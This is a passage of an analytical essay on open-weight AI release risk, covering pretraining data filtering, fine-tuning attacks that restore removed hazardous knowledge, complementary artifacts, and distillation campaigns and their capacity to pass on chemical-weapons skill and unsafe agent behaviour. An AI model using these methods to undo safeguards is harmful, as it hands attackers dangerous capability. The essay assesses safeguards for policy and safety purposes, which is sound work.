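Anthropic's experiments had a much smaller effect than those of O'Brien and colleagues. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models with and without documents that a classifier had flagged as useful for weapons of mass destruction. On WMDP questions, filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

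> (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The filtered models showed no significant loss in general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, writing, mathematics or code. However, the unfiltered model had so little knowledge of the hazardous subjects that the experiment provides little evidence about filtering a strong model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would undo the effect.

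The researchers' most useful finding may be that a filter's test scores can be misleading. They compared several ways of detecting hazardous documents, using examples written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labeled examples scored 0.94. But when the researchers used Claude to recheck the documents the small model had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more weapons knowledge than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones they used to compare the filters.

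Even an excellent filter misses many hazardous documents in a collection of this size. If the data contains 100,000 of them and the filter catches 99%, 1,000 remain. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filtering to keep them from learning the hazardous material.

So far, filtering has reduced performance on the targeted subject more in larger models. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion weights, and Maiwald and colleagues cite another study from 2026 that found the same in models of up to 5 billion. But neither study tested models as large as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which has 6.9 billion weights, and today's best open-weight models are more than 100 times larger than that.

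Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, the best-known case at larger scale. It is hard to tell why, because developers seldom disclose how much they removed or how they checked the result. A developer that wants credit for filtering should publish the filter's error rates and how much filtering changed the model's scores.

### Can an attacker add the knowledge back?

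The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50 at current prices. They also read the results less favorably than O'Brien and colleagues, judging that it takes roughly 10,000 steps to recover the lost knowledge. On either reading, filtering raised the cost of an attack from almost nothing to an amount most people could afford.

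A bigger model would cost more to attack. Inkling is about 140 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. If the cost grew in proportion to size, the same run would cost about $7,000, and one with ten times as much text would cost $70,000. These very rough figures suggest that filtering would stop an amateur much more reliably than a funded group.

An attacker also needs the missing documents. O'Brien and colleagues already had a collection, the biology papers they had used to build their word list. Someone who had to find and clean thousands of papers would need more time and probably some expertise, unless the developer had published a list of what it removed.

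Biological models provide a second test, because their developers rely heavily on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. The model gained a modest ability when researchers fine-tuned it on some of these viruses, but nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the share of the lost ability that returned is unknown.

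Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, solved this problem by training protein models in pairs. They used the popular ESM-2 design, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and removed different sets of viral proteins from the training data. Among other things, they measured how well each model's predictions about mutations matched laboratory results.

Filtering worked better as the models grew. From the smallest model size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the loss came from a single family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models handled best. For some other families, filtering made almost no difference to mutation predictions.

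Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive recovery, for the largest model, cost between $47 and $79, while the equivalent for a model about a fifth of the size cost roughly $15. The cost rises with scale, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Their estimates exclude the work of collecting the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the sequences are already in public databases.

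This looks like a much weaker safeguard than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but the costs are similar. Filtering seems impressive compared with unlearning, but not compared with what an attacker can spend. O'Brien draws much the same conclusion in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution, and urges developers of open-weight models to invest in tamper-resistant methods immediately.

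### Can a stronger model work it out?

A model could in principle recover a missing fact by reasoning from facts it has. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models were surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from information scattered across their training data. Nobody appears to have tested whether a filtered model near the frontier can do this with hazardous biology.

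The protein experiments give mixed evidence. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, their medium-sized models did worse mainly on those families. This suggests that the models could not easily make up for missing data on a family by generalizing from its relatives, which is encouraging for proposals to restrict new data on dangerous pathogens.

However, fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of *non-viral* proteins also improved its predictions about viral ones, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's score by only 2.8 percentage points on a test of protein structure that used its internal activity. A developer therefore needs to check what a filtered model represents internally as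 well as what it outputs. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports both checks for Evo 2, before and after fine-tuning.

How long a model stays ignorant of material left out of its training probably depends on how people first learned it. Reasoning can't reliably replace an experiment that showed which of several plausible mutations makes a virus spread, so a model without the result would have to guess. With a software flaw, a model can run the program and see what happens, so it can make its own discoveries. This may be the main reason to expect filtering to last longer in biology than in hacking.

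Filtering may not work indefinitely in biology either. Models increasingly search the web and read papers as they work, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could already use a passage included in their prompt. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but to stop working as models become more capable.

### Testing filtered weights before release

A developer should test a filtered model against an attacker who has the missing material. The developer could fine-tune a copy on the removed documents, give it a search tool, and then run dangerous-capability tests on it. Acceptable results from that copy are much stronger evidence that the weights are safe to publish than a low score from the filtered model without these additions.

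Researchers can measure what a filter achieved by also training an unfiltered model, but that model may be dangerous. Moonshot's comparison required a version that could exploit 90.5% of the flaws in its test. EleutherAI released both its filtered and unfiltered models because the knowledge it studied was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their weights, the removed data and their fine-tuning code, and acknowledged that even their main conclusion could be an information hazard.

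Filtering also does little good if attackers can download a comparable unfiltered model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test. Cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills lowered its score from above DeepSeek's to below it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what open models can do. But anyone who wants a more capable hacking model can still use DeepSeek's, which scored 4.7 points higher than the released Kimi model.

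## Parts that become dangerous in combination

DeepSeek's open model made Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to an attacker, because either one would do much the same job. Other artifacts make each other more useful. A reliable grader of virology protocols is valuable to someone whose model writes one good protocol in a hundred, because it can pick that one out. The same grader is useless if the model never writes a good protocol. A developer who assesses each artifact alone will miss both effects.

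In economic terms, two artifacts are *substitutes* if each adds less uplift once the other is public, and *complements* if each adds more. Nobel and colleagues give the example of published weights and the chips needed to run them, which are complements.

### Why the scarce ingredient matters most

Suppose a harmful project needs computing power, a model that sometimes produces the right answer, and a reliable way to tell which answer is right. A group has a 0.9 chance of getting the computing power, a 0.9 chance of getting the model and a 0.05 chance of getting the reliable check. If these chances are independent, the group gets everything it needs about 4% of the time:

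> 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0405

If somebody publishes a reliable check, the group is certain to have one, and its chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Publishing a model that makes that ingredient certain instead raises the chance only to 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%. The check adds 77 percentage points and the model less than half a point, even though the model probably cost far more to build and got more attention.

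In general, making an ingredient certain adds:

> (1 − chance of already having it) × (chances of having each of the others, multiplied together)

Disclosing an artifact adds little danger when a substitute is already available or when another part needed to use it is missing. An artifact is therefore most dangerous when it supplies something scarce and the other parts are easy to get.

The right-hand factor, the group's chance of getting a good enough open model, can change without the developer doing anything. A few years earlier, when open models were worse, the same group might have had only a 0.05 chance of getting one. Publishing the check would then have raised its overall chance of success from 0.2% to 4.5%, which the developer might reasonably have accepted. If another company later published a much better model, raising the chance of getting a good enough one to 0.9, the group's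 overall chance would rise to 81%, and nobody could withdraw the check.

These numbers are invented. Real ingredients come in degrees, and the chances are rarely independent, because a group that can pay for computing can often pay for expertise too. But experiments support the basic point. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse models together even when each is safe alone, and concluded that safe releases require "persistent deployment decisions". A company that sells access can keep making such decisions, whereas one that publishes weights has to guess beforehand what others will release later.

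### Applying the rule to pairs

**A specialist scorer and an open generator.** Automatic scorers are common in hacking, so the scarce part is a capable model. In biology, the scorer is more likely to be scarce. A company considering whether to publish a virology scorer should therefore test it with the best open model available, and allow for better models in the next year or two.

People can also use a company's chat model as a scorer without having its reward model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, including grading tasks that used Claude as a reward model. Paid access to a strong chat model can therefore partly replace a published scorer. The company can end this access by closing accounts, but it can't recall a scorer that people have downloaded.

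**A sparse autoencoder and open weights.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is of little use without the weights of the model it was trained on. If those weights leaked, a published SAE would still add little risk, because simpler ways of changing the model are good substitutes for it.

**Private test questions and a training setup.** Test questions with expert answers can help with training only if someone also has training code and model weights. The code and weights are already easy to get, so the expert answers are the scarce part.

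Test material may also spread through a model's outputs. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were trained on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and other models were then trained on their outputs. Every model in the second group improved on GPQA, including those trained only on number sequences. The improvement might reflect knowledge of that particular test more than better scientific ability. Still, a company that trained a product on private virology questions could not assume that keeping the questions secret was enough to prevent this kind of transfer.

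### Ordinary answers and hidden reasoning

A company that sells access to a model discloses enormous numbers of the model's everyday answers. Other developers can use these answers for *distillation*, training a weaker "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

In the original 2015 version, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. If the teacher gives one word a 70% chance and another 25%, the student learns to treat both as reasonable. Companies that sell access to a closed model usually return only the chosen words, so outsiders mostly train students on that text.

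Distillation is routine. Companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and academics use it in research. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

The most useful text for training a student model is often the *reasoning trace*, the working a model writes before its final answer. On a hard problem, the student can then imitate the steps as well as the answer. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), companies typically obscure the full traces for this reason. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's traces, and that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

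Hiding reasoning traces makes outside research harder. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, recalls in the Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that prominent early research on reasoning used traces from Google's Gemini. Google then hid them, probably because it feared distillation. Open-weight reasoning models still show their traces, but these are only a partial substitute because the best closed models can do things the open ones can't.

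### The American accusations and the Chinese reply

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on what they described as industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers to get around regional restrictions and designed some of their methods to extract reasoning. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

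The advisory contains at least one error. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was on sale by then. The error is a reason not to rely on every detail, but it doesn't refute the general accusation, which matches what several American companies had reported.

China rejected the accusations. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan Ho-him, 2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry urging the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Officials had been somewhat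 more accommodating in private talks in Chengdu in July, which *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, describes. Chinese regulators defended distillation there as standard practice and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

### How much of the narrowing gap does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a policy research center at Georgetown University, said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary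 factor.

The amount of distillation varies greatly between companies. Of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February, it attributed about 13 million to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot. Lambert estimates that these two companies could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve their post-training meaningfully, but considers DeepSeek's share negligible. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that DeepSeek nevertheless makes some of China's most powerful models. But Anthropic could count only the use of Claude that it detected, so DeepSeek may have distilled other models more heavily.

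Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate the effect of distillation. In one example, a model with 32 billion weights trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs scored 62.1% on GPQA, while R1 itself scored 71.5%. A model with 1.5 billion weights trained the same way scored only 33.8%. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation can cut the computing a company needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold, which is roughly the computing disadvantage many Chinese developers face. These developers also have to do much of their own reinforcement learning.

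Distillation probably helps a lot, but the agencies' claim that it is the core of Chinese AI development goes beyond the public evidence. The agencies documented the scale of the campaigns much better than their effect. Measuring the effect would require training similar models with and without the distilled outputs.

### Does distillation pass on dangerous skills?

The agencies' lists of skills for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun include coding, mathematics, legal work and customer service, but don't mention biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking. The Frontier Model Forum argues that scientific reasoning and coding skill could still increase the risks in those three areas, but it does not measure the effect.

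Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, provide the most direct evidence. The team, which included several Anthropic researchers, fine-tuned open-weight models that no longer refused requests on a frontier model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. They then tested the models on eight chemical-weapons tasks and calculated how much of the gap to the frontier model each had closed:

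> share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (frontier model's score − score before)

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B closed about 39% of its gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet after training on Claude's answers. Training on chemistry textbooks or on Llama's own answers gave little or no improvement, so Claude's answers contained something the other sources lacked. Claude's answers on less closely related subjects helped much less.

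Starting from the same weights, Llama closed 71% of the gap when trained on answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, compared with 51% when trained on openly harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The risk from weights that Meta had already published grew because another company released a better model, even though that model refused harmful requests.

The experiment measured the quality of written instructions, but nobody tested whether they worked. The AI model that graded them agreed with human experts on 88% of comparisons but caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had deliberately introduced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so coming close to it does not show that Llama became dangerous. The trend is more worrying than the 2026 result, and a developer assessing open weights should test a copy trained on answers from the strongest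 commercial models.

Distillation transfers some traits more easily than others. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may be one example, since the agencies say Moonshot trained it partly on outputs from Claude Fable 5, which has filters against hacking requests. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* reports that a hidden habit of refusing certain requests passed on only weakly through text. This fits Anthropic's claim, which it did not test, that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. Unsafe behavior can transfer more easily: *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that it passed from one AI agent to another even though the researchers had filtered the training data.

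Selective transfer can also be useful for safety. Unlearning can leave dangerous knowledge hidden in a model, but this knowledge seldom shows in the model's answers. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that a new model trained on those answers gained the wanted skills without the hidden knowledge. The new model was about as slow to learn the dangerous material as a model that had never been trained on it.

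### A limit on secrecy

Almost any part of a model could later complete a dangerous combination, so a company could use this reasoning to justify withholding everything. Companies are strongly tempted to do so because hiding reasoning traces protects their revenue as well as safety.

Toner told the Senate that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks. She said the most valuable information, such as test results and a developer's reasons for thinking its safeguards are sufficient, overlaps very little with trade secrets. Sokhansanj wants the government to find out whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, and whether open-weight models already give the same uplift, before it imposes stronger restrictions.

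Their arguments suggest a test for any developer that wants to withhold an artifact because of what others might combine it with. The developer should:

1. name the other ingredients, and say who has them or will probably have them by a particular date;
2. show that the artifact supplies something people can't already get from open models, publications or products on sale;
3. explain why removing the hazardous part, or showing the artifact only to auditors, would not be enough;
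4. set a date for reconsidering the decision.

The risk of dangerous combinations is a weak reason to withhold an ordinary reward model, because many substitutes exist. It is also a weak reason to withhold a classifier's overall error rate, since it is hard to name any other ingredients that would make that number dangerous. The case for withholding a frontier model's raw reasoning about pathogens is stronger, because open-weight models that could learn from it already exist and their own reasoning is probably worse. But an auditor could read the reasoning on the developer's premises without taking a copy, so the developer would have a case for withholding it from the public but not from the auditor.
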